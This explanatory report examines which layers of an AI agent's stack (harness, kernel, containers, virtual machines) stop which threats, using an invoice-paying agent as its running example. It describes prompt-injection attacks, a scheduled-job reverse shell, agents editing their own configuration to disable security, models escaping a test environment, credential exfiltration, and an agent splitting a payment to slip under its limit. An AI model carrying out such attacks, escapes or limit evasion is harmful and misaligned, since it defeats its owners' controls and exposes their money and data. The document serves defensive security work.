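# Which Layers of an AI Agent's Software Stack Block Which Threats

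## What is an agent's software stack, and how can it be attacked?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The program, called the *harness*, carries out the actions the model specifies and returns the results to it. The model and harness run on the same layers as any other software: an operating system, a processor beneath it, and usually a container or virtual machine. The model, the harness, and these layers make up the agent's software stack. Each layer can block some, but not all, of the things that an agent or someone attacking it tries to do.

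A small firm might use an agent to read suppliers' email, compare each invoice with the firm's orders and receipts, and pay through the firm's bank. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) built a test version of such an accounts office in which five agents share the job. In a simpler setup, one agent does the whole job and so holds every permission the job requires.

### One request on its way down

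*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) gives a short algorithm for what happens after an owner types a request such as "pay this month's invoices". The harness assembles a system prompt from the session's history, the agent's long-term memory and descriptions of the available tools. It then sends the model a list of messages containing that prompt and the owner's request. The model can act only by returning text. If the text has the agreed form of a tool call, such as a call to `read_inbox` with a range of dates, the harness parses it, runs the tool, appends the result to the list and sends the longer list back to the model. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or the harness reaches its limit on steps.

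The list is the weak point because it holds suppliers' emails alongside the owner's request, and the model receives both as text. A supplier, or someone posing as one, can write in an invoice that the agent should send the whole outstanding balance to a new account, and the model may follow this instruction as if it came from the owner. Hiding instructions in text the agent reads is called *prompt injection*. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, calls this form indirect, to distinguish it from attacks in which the user types the malicious text. All four open-source agents that Pirch and colleagues examined put trusted and untrusted text into one context. The researchers treat the model as wholly untrusted because they think nobody will make models reliably resistant to such manipulation in the foreseeable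 future.

A tool often runs as a separate program, called a *tool server*, and the agent calls it by sending a message. Many agents do this through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. A message to pay an invoice, for example, contains the name of a function and its arguments (payee, account number and amount).

The tool server is an ordinary program, so it cannot access a disk or a network card directly. It has to make a *system call*, a request to the kernel, which is the core of the operating system and controls the machine's resources. To read a PDF invoice, the server requests that the file be opened, and the kernel checks the file's permissions against the server's user account. To pay the invoice, the server requests a connection to the bank's address and sends encrypted bytes over it.

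The server may run in a *container*, a group of processes to which the kernel gives a restricted view of files, the network and other processes. All ordinary containers on a machine share its kernel. A *virtual machine* has its own kernel, and a *hypervisor* underneath divides the physical machine among several virtual machines.

At the bottom of the stack, the processor checks references to memory. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes the simplest version, in which a register holds the lowest address a program may use and the length of its region. The hardware compares every memory reference with those two numbers. Only the supervisor, the forerunner of today's kernel, can reload the register, because only the supervisor runs with a privilege bit on. Modern processors use page tables instead, but the kernel still depends on the hardware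 to keep other programs out of its memory.

### What each layer can see

Little of the request's meaning reaches the lower layers. The harness holds the whole conversation. The tool server receives a function name and arguments, but not the email that prompted them. The kernel receives a file name or network address and the identity of the calling process. The hypervisor mostly handles a virtual machine's use of memory and devices.

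The upper layers also miss some events. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who gets an agent to install an hourly scheduled job on a Linux machine. An hour later the system's scheduler, which is not part of the agent, runs the job and opens a connection that gives the attacker a command line. The harness's log includes the request and the installation but not the connection. The connection appears in the kernel's log, but the text of the request doesn't, because it was encrypted in transit. Administrators routinely edit the schedule file, so telling whether an edit is malicious requires knowing the request behind it.

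An earlier tool, *AgentSight* (2025), aimed to bridge this "semantic gap" by recording model traffic and system calls together. According to Bao and colleagues, it matches them by process ancestry, closeness in time and similarity of text, so it can't trace a job that an unrelated process runs an hour later. Their own tool labels each model interaction and carries the label over to the files and network connections the agent touches, so the scheduler picks up the label when it opens the script. The tool traced both attacks they staged and added at most 8% to the running time of three coding tasks. They have not measured how often labels spread too far or go missing. The tool only records activity, so an investigator can use it to reconstruct an attack afterwards, but it can't stop one.

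### Six classes of threat

Sorting attacks by the boundary they cross shows which layer might be able to stop them. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) similarly labels threats partly by the point where information, authority or state passes between domains of trust. Six classes are enough to cover attacks on the stack.

In *overreach*, the agent, or code inside it, tries to use something it was not given access to. For example, the invoice agent reads an emailed request for salary figures and tries to open the payroll file. The boundary here is a permission, which some layer is supposed to check.

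An *escape* breaks the software that enforces the boundary. For example, an agent might run a script to extract figures from a supplier's spreadsheet, and the script might exploit a kernel bug to get out of its container. The script may then read the same payroll file, because the file's permission no longer protects it. OpenAI models got out of a test environment in a similar way in July 2026, through a flaw in the environment's proxy.

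*Forgery* is an attack on communication between parties, in which someone poses as a party that the agent or its tools trust, or alters or replays a message. For example, a rogue program on the firm's network might send the payment tool a second copy of last month's genuine payment order. Pirch and colleagues assume that the first pairing between user and agent is secure, because a successful impersonation at that stage would break every later check.

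In a *host attack*, whoever controls the machine reads or changes the agent running on it. If the firm rents its server, an employee of the hosting company could copy the bank credential out of the agent's memory. Work on agent security often leaves out host attacks. Pirch and colleagues exclude attackers with access to the host or its hardware. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) plans defences for agents on Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, and assumes that the kernel and the control software are trustworthy.

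A *side channel* leaks information through timing or shared hardware rather than through a permitted channel. Another customer running a program on the same processor could time that program's memory accesses and infer part of the key the agent uses to sign payments. The idea is old. Saltzer and Schroeder mention "traffic analysis", in which an intruder observes only the patterns of use and infers some of the content from them.

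*Misuse of granted access* crosses no software boundary. An agent is allowed to pay suppliers, and the bank tool receives a well-formed order from the right sender, but the money goes to a fraudster. In Alhindi's office, one agent approves payments and another makes them, but the approving agent can still approve a false invoice without failing any permission check. Similarly, in Podala Narasimha's setting, an agent can use a legitimate scaling command to set the number of running copies of a live service to zero.

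### What sets an attack off

These classes don't identify who or what began an attack. That is a separate question, because one cause can lead to several classes. A single poisoned email might get the invoice agent to seek out the payroll file (overreach), run a hostile script (escape) or pay the wrong account (misuse).

Injected text is the best-known way to attack an agent. A malicious plugin can also attack it by running hostile code or by putting instructions in the output that the model reads. Pirch and colleagues report that in February 2026 the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. Outsiders may also directly exploit bugs in the agent's software. OpenClaw was released in November 2025, and by May 2026 it had more than 100 catalogued vulnerabilities, five of them critical. Podala Narasimha adds insider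 attacks, in which an employee with few access rights asks the agent to do something the employee's own account can't.

Even without an attacker, a model may pursue its task by means nobody intended. For example, an agent told to clear the month's invoices might split one that exceeds its payment limit into two payments. The Frontier Model Forum brief focuses on attacks but notes that the same layers are relevant to this kind of accident.

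An attack can also take effect long after it begins. In the second attack that Bao and colleagues staged, one session wrote an instruction into a file that agents read when they start. A later session ran the planted command while answering an ordinary request.

The layers below the harness enforce the same restrictions whether a model has been hijacked or is merely mistaken. For example, if the kernel denies access to the payroll file, the model can't open it in either case. Podala Narasimha bases the whole design on this, assuming that the injection has already succeeded and that the attacker chooses every tool call and argument.

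### Terms from computer security

Most concepts for judging these layers are older than language models. The *trusted computing base* for a security property is all the code and hardware that must work correctly for the property to hold. If only a check in the harness keeps the invoice agent out of the payroll file, the trusted computing base includes the harness, its libraries, the kernel and the processor. If the agent instead runs under an account without rights to the file, the kernel blocks access, and a bug in the harness no longer exposes the file.

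A *reference monitor* is a component that checks every access. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, set three requirements for one: it must be tamper-proof, every access must go through it, and it must be small enough to analyze and test completely. The report applied these requirements to GCOS III, an operating system of the time. The hardware confined a user's program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even when acting for the user. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor would not meet the size requirement, because it and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions.

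Many harnesses would fail the same test. *AgentKernel* (2026) points out that their guardrails are optional libraries that an agent framework can skip, and that common agents keep their file-access checks at the same privilege level as the code that processes the model's input. For the invoice agent, a monitor would have to cover every route to the bank, including any route a script takes to bypass the payment tool.

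Under *least privilege*, as Saltzer and Schroeder define it, every program and user works with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. The invoice agent needs the suppliers' mailbox, the order records and a way to pay, but not access to payroll or the right to add new payees. Removing unneeded rights reduces the damage a hijacked agent can do, though the agent must keep the right to pay.

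Ordinary operating systems make it awkward to trim an agent's authority. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term *ambient authority* for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. On Unix, a program asks to open a file by name, without presenting a credential, and the request succeeds if the program's account has the right. An agent that runs under the owner's account can therefore open every file the owner can, whatever the task. A *capability* is an unforgeable reference to an object that also carries the right to use it in stated ways. If the agent holds capabilities only for the mailbox, the records and the payment function, it has no way to request the payroll file.

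The last of these terms comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. The compiler had permission to write usage statistics in its own directory, which also held the company's billing records. A user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost. The compiler was a *confused deputy* because it had authority from both the company and the user but no way to state which it was using. Hardy's remedy was to have the user pass a capability for the output file instead of its name, since a user with no right to the billing file would not have a capability for it.

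The invoice agent is in the same position as the compiler. The supplier provides an account number, the firm provides the right to pay, and the agent uses that right to pay the account. If the agent could pay only by using references to payees that the firm had set up, an account number in an email could not redirect a payment. A registered supplier who billed for goods that never arrived would still get paid unless someone compared the bill with the receipts.

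### What a layer can block

A layer blocks an attack only if the attack has to pass through it and the layer can distinguish the attack from legitimate use. In Kubernetes, for example, the standard permissions cover actions on types of object, so they can allow or forbid an agent to change the number of copies of a service, but they cannot allow every number except zero. Podala Narasimha adds a rule in the cluster's central server that checks the content of each request and rejects any that would set the number to zero. An agent with a stolen credential might bypass a gateway that filters tool calls, but its request must still reach the central server to change anything.

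The same test gives mixed results for the invoice agent. The kernel controls access to every file and connection, so it can block overreach. It can't identify a fraudulent payment, because that payment produces the same system calls to the same bank address as a legitimate one. The bank tool receives the payee and the amount, so it can refuse an unknown account or a sum over a limit. However, a false invoice of the usual size from a registered supplier would pass both checks.

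Even a perfect reference monitor leaves gaps of this kind. Anderson noted that the concept assumes reliable identification of users, physical protection of the machine, protected communications and working hardware. Forgery and host attacks violate those assumptions.

### How practitioners divide the stack

Practitioners tend to divide the stack into fewer, broader layers. The Frontier Model Forum's brief, published in June 2026, uses four headings and splits one in two.

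| Heading in the brief | Typical controls | Place in the stack |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Training the model to rank trusted instructions above untrusted ones | The model |
| System, deterministic | Sandboxes, limits on files, limits on outgoing network traffic | Mostly the operating system, containers and virtual machines |
| System, probabilistic | Classifiers that flag likely attacks | Around or inside the model |
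| Harness | Monitoring, logging, checks on links before the agent opens them | The harness |
| Tools | Directories of vetted tools, trials in a sandbox | Tool servers |

The most useful distinction in this scheme is between controls that always hold and controls that only make an attack less likely to succeed. The brief warns against relying on detection alone and recommends placing limits outside the model's reasoning, where no text in its context can override them. It also cites the "lethal trifecta", a rule of thumb that an agent becomes far more dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The invoice agent has all three. Accepting mail only from known senders would reduce its exposure to untrusted content, but would also block every new supplier.

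The scheme is too coarse, though, to show which layer stops which threat. It puts sandboxing, file limits and network limits under one heading and has no heading for hardware, so it cannot show whether a given sandbox would survive a kernel bug or a dishonest hosting company. Podala Narasimha divides the stack into seven technical layers, with separate ones for identity, authorisation, isolation of running code and network traffic. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends the harness as a natural control point because the agent's actions pass through it. This is true of tool calls, but not of a scheduled job that runs after the agent has exited.

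## What can the host operating system stop?

The kernel can refuse a program's system calls. It has several mechanisms for deciding, and a request has to pass all that apply.

### How a kernel confines a process

The oldest mechanism protects memory. The kernel gives every running program, or *process*, its own *address space*, defined by page tables that translate the program's addresses into places in physical memory. A program can't address memory that its tables don't cover. If the invoice agent's PDF reader and payment tool run as separate processes, a malicious PDF that takes over the reader can't directly read the bank credential from the payment tool's memory. It may still be able to read the credential through `ptrace`, the system call that debuggers use to inspect other processes, if both processes run under the same account and nothing restricts the call.

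Each file has an owner and permissions that specify which accounts may read, write or execute it. Under this system, called *discretionary access control*, the owner can change the permissions at will, and so can any program running under the owner's account.

Under *mandatory access control*, the system applies rules that a file's owner can't override. Windows, for example, gives processes and files integrity levels. A low-integrity process can't write to a medium-integrity file even if the file's own permissions allow it, as Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, an account of the sandbox for OpenAI's coding agent. On Linux, administrators can use modules such as AppArmor and SELinux to write rules for particular programs. Such a rule could keep the invoice agent out of the payroll folder even when the agent runs as the folder's owner.

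*Seccomp*, a Linux feature, filters system calls. A process installs a filter, a small program that the kernel runs on each later system call. The filter can allow the call, return an error or kill the process, and child processes inherit it. It receives the call's number and arguments but can't follow pointers, and a program passes a file's name as a pointer to text in memory. So the filter can block the opening of all files, but it can't allow a program to open invoices while blocking payroll files. The purpose of system-call filtering is to reduce the amount of kernel code a program can reach, and so the number of kernel bugs it can exploit. It "isn't a sandbox", according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*.

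Landlock supplies the missing file rules. It lets a process without administrator rights list the folders it needs and give up access to everything else (Salaün, 2026, *Landlock*). The restrictions also apply to any child processes it starts later, and nobody can lift them from a running process, though the process can add more. Landlock can also restrict network connections, but only by port number, so a rule that opens port 443 for the bank also opens it for an attacker's web server. Older kernels support fewer kinds of rule, and Salaün recommends that programs leave out any that the running kernel lacks, so the same agent may have weaker protection on an older kernel.

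The macOS counterpart is *Seatbelt*, which applies a written profile to a command and all its subprocesses. Apple introduced it in 2007 and deprecated it in 2016, but Chrome still uses it, and so does the code editor Cursor. According to *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland), Cursor chose Seatbelt because virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory, and containers would have limited the agent to Linux programs.

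### One refused read

Suppose the firm's owner runs the invoice agent on Linux under her own account. The harness uses Landlock to restrict every shell command to the invoices, the order records and the system's programs. Someone emails a request for salary figures, and the model responds with a tool call to run `cat` on the payroll file.

1. The harness starts a shell, which starts `cat`. Both inherit the Landlock restriction.
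2. `cat` makes the system call `openat`, passing a pointer to the file's name. The processor switches to privileged mode and continues in the kernel.
3. The seccomp filter, if there is one, checks the call's number. It lets `openat` through, because almost every program has to open files.
4. The kernel follows the path to the file and checks the ordinary permissions. The owner may read her own payroll file, so this check passes as well.
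5. Landlock looks for a rule that grants reading on the file or on any folder above it. It finds none, and the kernel returns an error.
6. `cat` prints "Permission denied". The harness adds those words to the model's list of messages.

None of the file's contents entered the process's memory. A Python script, a renamed copy of `cat` or a disguised command would have failed at the same step, since each has to open the file. A harness rule that bans certain commands checks the command's text, so a reworded command can get past it. If the firm had given the agent its own account with no rights to payroll, the read would have failed at step 4 even without Landlock.

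### Why agents usually get the file anyway

Most agents don't have their own user account. Wiesen writes that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs by default with the permissions of the person using it, which is why it needs a sandbox. Without one, the payroll request passes step 4, which is then the last step.

Many agents have rules against such reads, but the kernel doesn't enforce them. Some are sentences in the system prompt, which later text in the context can override. Others are checks in the harness, which work only for actions that go through the harness. Wiesen's first Windows prototype shows how weak a rule can be when programs can ignore it. To cut commands off from the internet without administrator rights, the prototype set environment variables that directed web traffic to a dead address. This stopped Git and package installers, but any program that ignored the variables could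 connect directly. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory", and OpenAI replaced it.

Rules can also be stored in files that the agent or an attacker can write to. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three reported vulnerabilities in the company's coding agent, Claude Code, that took effect before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, a downloaded project's settings file contained a command to run automatically, and Claude Code ran it before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic has since changed Claude Code to read such files only after the user confirms that they trust the folder.

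Asking a person to approve each action hasn't worked well as a substitute for operating system controls. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of requests, and paid less attention the more they received. In an internal test in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste in a prompt that included, among routine steps, an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. A rule blocking Claude's access to the credentials file would have prevented the theft in every run.

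### How coding agents use these mechanisms

Coding agents have adopted operating-system sandboxes faster than other kinds of agent, partly to reduce these approval requests. Anthropic documents the sandbox in Claude Code, OpenAI's *Sandbox* covers the one in Codex, and the code editor company Zed describes a similar design. In *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security*, Plaskett (2026) independently checked the defaults of Claude Code and Cursor on behalf of the security firm NCC Group.

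| Product | On by default | macOS | Linux | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | Seatbelt | bubblewrap | Only inside WSL2 |
| Codex | Yes | Seatbelt | bubblewrap | OpenAI's own sandbox, or Linux's inside WSL2 |
| Cursor (editor) | Yes, in Plaskett's check on macOS | Seatbelt | Landlock and seccomp | Linux sandbox inside WSL2 |
| Zed | Yes | Seatbelt | bubblewrap | Only inside WSL |

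WSL runs Linux programs on Windows. Bubblewrap gives a command a restricted view of files and the network through namespaces, the kernel feature behind containers.

The default policies limit writing much more than reading. In Claude Code, a sandboxed command can write to the project folder and a temporary folder, but it can read nearly the whole computer, including credential files. Codex's defaults are similar. The payroll read traced above would succeed under either tool's defaults. To block it, the firm would have to deny access to that file by name or, in Claude Code, turn on a setting that blocks reads outside the working folders.

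Both products compensate by restricting the network. Codex gives commands no internet access unless the user asks for it. Claude Code sends traffic through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks each hostname against a list of allowed hosts that starts empty. But a command's output goes back to the model, which has other tools. Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and their subprocesses. Its tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow rules in the harness instead, so the built-in reading tool may still open a file that shell commands are denied. Local tool servers run with the user's full access. Anthropic's remedy is to run all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox program.

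All the agents Plaskett reviewed can also run commands outside the sandbox, because some legitimate tools fail inside it. In Claude Code, the model can request to retry a failed command without the sandbox. Depending on the mode, a person or a classifier decides whether to allow the retry, or it runs without review. A standing rule that allows `curl`, a program for transferring data, also approves retrying `curl` outside the sandbox. If the sandbox can't start because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. Administrators can turn off both the retries and this fallback. The sandbox also blocks writes to most of the settings files that could widen a command's own access, unless someone has turned off its file restrictions entirely.

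One kernel protection can interfere with another. Recent versions of Ubuntu have an AppArmor policy that prevents bubblewrap from creating the namespaces it needs. Anthropic tells users to add an exception for bubblewrap alone. OpenAI gives a command that lifts the restriction for every program on the machine, which is quicker but exposes more of the kernel to all of them.

On Windows, OpenAI had to build the Codex sandbox from older Windows features. The Windows firewall can block a user account but can't single out a command that the user's agent started. The installer therefore creates two extra accounts, one with a firewall rule against all outgoing traffic and one without, and Codex runs each command under one of them. Windows allows a write only if both the account and a special identity that exists only for the sandbox have permission. This setup requires an installation step that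 needs administrator rights.

The makers' published figures mostly measure convenience. Anthropic reports 84% fewer permission requests with the sandbox, and Betts and colleagues report that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Neither figure measures how many attacks were blocked. Willison (2026), a software developer, complained that makers rarely document sandboxes well enough for him to know how far to trust them, though he praised Anthropic's account.

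### What happened when researchers attacked four agents

Pirch and colleagues tested the protections directly. They worked from an analogy between an agent's software and an operating system. The language model corresponds to the user, whom an operating system never relies on to behave well. The harness corresponds to the kernel, tools to system calls, and *skills* (packages of instructions that sometimes include programs) to ordinary programs. The model's context corresponds to memory, the agent's files to disk storage, the gateway that receives messages to the network, and the agent's timers to the scheduler.

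The processor uses privilege levels to protect a kernel from the programs the kernel supervises, but many harnesses have no such protection from their own tools. A tool that goes wrong can therefore rewrite the harness's file checks.

The team picked the most popular project on GitHub in each of four categories. OpenClaw has the widest range of functions and no sandbox by default. IronClaw is a rewrite in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. It runs some tools in a sandbox and limits the web addresses they can contact. Nanobot has a core loop of under 6,000 lines and an optional sandbox that works only on Linux. NemoClaw, from Nvidia, runs unmodified OpenClaw in a container with read-only system files and a filter on network traffic.

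The attacker in the study knows the agent's source code and default settings but can reach it only by sending messages over a chat channel or by supplying a skill, file or website. The team ran each agent in a virtual machine, restored it to the same state before each test, and monitored system calls to see whether the forbidden event occurred. They used default settings, except that they turned on Nanobot's sandbox. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries, so the results show which attacks are possible, not how often they would succeed.

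| Successful attacks, out of those that applied | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injecting commands or downloading new code | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Crossing between users, skills and memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Reaching the agent's code, settings or secrets | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Sending messages or fetching web pages | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
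| Tampering with logs or evading an audit | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| All | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

NemoClaw is the most informative case because it is OpenClaw with a sandbox around it. The sandbox stopped five attacks: overwriting the agent's code, changing its settings, reading secrets from its environment, reading a credential file and fetching an arbitrary web page. Each of these involves a file or connection the agent doesn't need, so a sandbox can deny it. The other eleven attacks still worked, including all five that crossed between users, skills and memory, because those took place within the space the agent is allowed to use.

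Two attacks succeeded against every agent. In one, a user told the agent a secret and another user got it by asking. If a firm's director and a clerk both chat with the same invoice agent, file permissions don't separate their conversations, because one process under one account holds both. In the other attack, the attacker got the agent to message a stranger, even though these agents are designed only to reply.

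Some failures came from plain mistakes. An attacker could tell IronClaw to edit its own configuration file and switch off security measures, despite its sandbox. OpenClaw's audit feature looked for the dangerous function `eval` only where the opening parenthesis was on the same line as the name.

A better model helped in some cases. The main tests used Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. When the team repeated them on OpenClaw with GPT-5.5, only five of the sixteen attacks worked, though the team didn't rework the prompts to overcome refusals. On IronClaw, six of twelve still worked with GPT-5.5, including the change to the configuration file, which the same model had not carried out on OpenClaw. Pirch and colleagues conclude that the choice of model has little effect on many of the attacks. Their OpenClaw results suggest a larger effect, but a file permission is much better protection than a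 refusal that depends on which harness surrounds the model.

Known techniques can repair much of this. Pirch and colleagues recommend using sandboxes and network filters as they stand, along with logs that an agent can add to but not alter. They would also lock the list of tools so that a skill can't swap a trusted program for its own. Other techniques need adapting. A harness could give each user a separate session and workspace, run each tool call with only the context it needs, and require skills to declare their permissions, as phone apps do. But permission requests would bring back approval fatigue, and a skill's needs are hard to declare in advance because the model selects tools at runtime.

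The researchers describe some agent capabilities as insecure by design but don't list them. The clearest case is a context that mixes trusted and untrusted text. Processors can mark a region of memory as data so nothing in it runs as code, but language models have no reliable equivalent. The researchers advise labeling untrusted text with its origin and checking the resulting tool calls outside the model.

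### The verdict on the six classes

The kernel is strongest against **overreach**. It can refuse access to a forbidden file or connection, whatever the reason for the request, if someone has written a narrow policy and every tool runs under it. The usual defaults are much looser, because the agent runs under the user's own account and has permission to read almost everything.

The kernel offers partial protection against an **escape**. Separate address spaces contain a hijacked program, and seccomp reduces the number of kernel bugs it can exploit. But the kernel enforces all these rules itself, so a serious kernel bug can defeat them all at once.

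The kernel does little about **forgery**. It can identify which local account a process runs under and keep one account from reading another's keys, but it can't check who wrote an email or whether a payment order is a replay. It can't stop a **host attack**, because whoever administers the machine can change the kernel or its rules. Separate address spaces block direct reads of another process's memory, but not a **side channel** through timing or a shared processor.

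The kernel cannot recognise **misuse of granted access**. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticOS*, explain that users authorise a task, but operating systems grant access to files and connections, which a hijacked agent can combine for another purpose. They propose a system in which an agent declares its task beforehand and receives only the functions that task requires. Anthropic encountered the problem in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. A malicious file contained instructions for Claude to upload the user's other documents to Anthropic's servers, using the attacker's account key. Claude had permission to read the documents, and the network filter had to allow Anthropic's address for the product to work, so the upload broke no rules and went through.

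## What do containers and virtual machines add?

The host's kernel enforces file permissions, Landlock and seccomp, and the program they restrict still sends its system calls to that kernel. A container adds more restrictions of this kind, while a virtual machine gives the program a different kernel to call. Some systems fall between the two.

The difference matters most when an agent runs code that nobody has checked, such as the hostile script in the supplier's spreadsheet from the earlier example. That script can attack only the software it can reach, and a container, gVisor, Firecracker and QEMU expose very different amounts to it.

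### What the script can reach

In a container, the script runs as an ordinary process on the host, so when it opens a file, the call goes to the host's kernel. Browserbase, a company that runs web browsers for agents, says the Linux kernel has about 30 million lines of code and more than 400 system calls. No machine loads all of that code, and container software usually blocks some of the calls, but blocking many of them breaks programs. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) cites a count of 224 different system calls needed to run a typical Ubuntu installation without problems.

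That much code contains many bugs. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported in November 2026 that one automated run had found 948 flaws in Linux that let a program gain more rights than its account has. The run, which also generated patches, cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. A program in a container might not be able to reach all of these flaws, but all containers on a machine share its kernel.

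*gVisor*, an open-source project from Google, puts a substitute kernel between the script and the host. According to gVisor's introduction for security researchers, its main component, the Sentry, intercepts every system call and handles it with its own code. If the script requests its process number, the Sentry finds it in its own table without calling the host. If the script opens a file, a helper process can supply it from the folders the sandbox may use. The Sentry is an ordinary program, and a strict seccomp filter limits the calls it can make to the host. *Gvisor inside* (2018) found 55 permitted host calls in one of its logs. To take over the host through system calls, an attacker would normally have to exploit the Sentry and then the host's kernel, which share no code. However, gVisor slows system calls, and programs fail if they need a Linux feature it hasn't reimplemented.

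*Firecracker*, which Amazon built for its Lambda cloud service, runs small virtual machines, or *microVMs*. Inside a microVM, the script calls its own Linux kernel, the *guest kernel*, which opens the file on a virtual disk. The virtual machine hands control to the host only when it needs something from outside, such as data from that disk. On the host, a part of the Linux kernel called KVM manages the processor's virtualization features, and a program called a *virtual machine monitor* imitates the hardware. Firecracker is a monitor that imitates only a network card, a disk, a serial console and a keyboard with just a reset button. Agache and colleagues treat the guest kernel as hostile, so they can leave all its system calls available to the script.

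*QEMU* is a much larger monitor that also works with KVM. It can imitate graphics cards, USB ports, sound cards and older hardware, so it can run Windows or a full desktop, which Firecracker can't. Each imitated device is code on the host that a hostile guest can send data to.

| Boundary | What untrusted code can call | Main code behind it | Start-up and memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host kernel's 400 or more system calls, minus any blocked ones | Linux kernel, about 30 million lines | Milliseconds, with no second kernel |
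| gVisor | The Sentry, which had 55 host calls available in an early version | The Sentry and the parts of the host kernel it uses | No second Linux kernel to boot, but slower system calls |
| Firecracker | A guest kernel, then a handful of virtual devices | About 50,000 lines, plus 120,000 in KVM | Under 125 milliseconds and under 5 MB |
| QEMU/KVM | A guest kernel, then many virtual devices | 1.4 to 2 million lines, plus 120,000 in KVM | Usually seconds |

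The figures for virtual machines are from Agache and colleagues, except for QEMU's upper figure. That figure is more recent and comes from E2B, which sells sandboxes for agents. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a system that gives every agent job its own microVM, reports a somewhat higher boot time for Firecracker, in the low hundreds of milliseconds. Firecracker relies on the host's kernel for networking, storage and scheduling, so its trusted computing base is much larger than its own code.

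Less code doesn't guarantee a stronger boundary. gVisor's *Security Model* warns against assuming that virtualization hardware makes a system safer, because the code that imitates a device can be more complex than a simple system call. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a microVM sandbox for Macs, leaves open whether microVMs are stronger than Seatbelt, the macOS policy system. Agache and colleagues offer some evidence for virtual machines. They cite a study that found that only 3% of kernel bugs were in frequently used code, and in their experience a virtual machine monitor mostly uses that code.

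### Namespaces, limits and fresh starts

Containers also limit what an agent can see. The kernel normally keeps one list of processes, one arrangement of folders and one set of network connections for the whole machine. With *namespaces*, it keeps separate ones for each container. If nobody has added the payroll folder to the invoice agent's container, the agent's attempt to read the payroll file fails with "No such file or directory". This defends against overreach. The coding agents' sandboxes described earlier let a command read nearly the whole computer unless someone forbids it. A container has only the folders that someone put there, so an oversight in setting it up usually breaks the task instead of exposing a file.

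*Control groups* limit how much memory, processor time and disk traffic a set of processes can use, to keep code from taking more than its share of the machine. If a malicious spreadsheet expands until it fills the container's memory, the kernel can kill the process reading it while the firm's other programs keep running. gVisor relies on the host's control groups for the same protection.

*Disposable environments* address attacks that leave something behind for later, such as the scheduled job and the planted instruction in the attacks that Bao and colleagues staged. Neither would survive if the firm deleted the environment after each batch of invoices and started the next batch from a clean copy. With Firecracker, one host can start up to 150 microVMs a second, and the monitor can save a machine's state before it runs unknown code and restore it afterwards, as the hosting company Fly.io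 explains in *What Is a Firecracker microVM?* But a fresh start can't undo a payment or an email that the agent has already sent. It also won't remove a planted instruction from the agent's long-term memory if the firm copies that memory into each new environment.

### Controlling outgoing traffic

Code in a sandbox can still send out whatever it is allowed to read, unless something restricts its network traffic. Most sandboxes allow connections only to destinations on an *allowlist*. Many route traffic through a *proxy*, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections for the agent and can check domain names as well as IP addresses.

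Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, describe how OpenShell, Nvidia's software for running agents in sandboxes, does this:

1. The agent tries to open a connection. A small process called the broker traps the attempt and forwards it to a supervisor outside the sandbox.
2. The supervisor checks the destination against the owner's policy.
3. If the policy allows it, the supervisor opens the real connection, adds any credential it needs and relays the data.
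4. A separate network rule blocks every route out of the sandbox except the one to the supervisor, so a program that avoids the broker can't connect to anything else.

OpenAI's first Windows prototype for Codex lacked such a rule.

Adding the bank credential outside the sandbox prevents a hijacked invoice agent from copying it for someone to use elsewhere, though the agent could still order payments while it was running. Vercel, a cloud company that sells a Firecracker sandbox, uses the same method. IT Brief reports that Vercel's firewall can add credentials to approved requests and runs on the host, where code in the sandbox can't turn it off.

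A list of domains can't block adding a payee without also blocking payments if both requests go to the same bank domain. *Sandlock* (2026), which presents a sandbox for short agent scripts, recommends rules that also cover the type of request and the path within the site. The invoice agent could then submit payments but not add payees, provided the bank uses different paths for the two. To read the path, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, so it handles the firm's secrets and becomes part of the trusted computing base.

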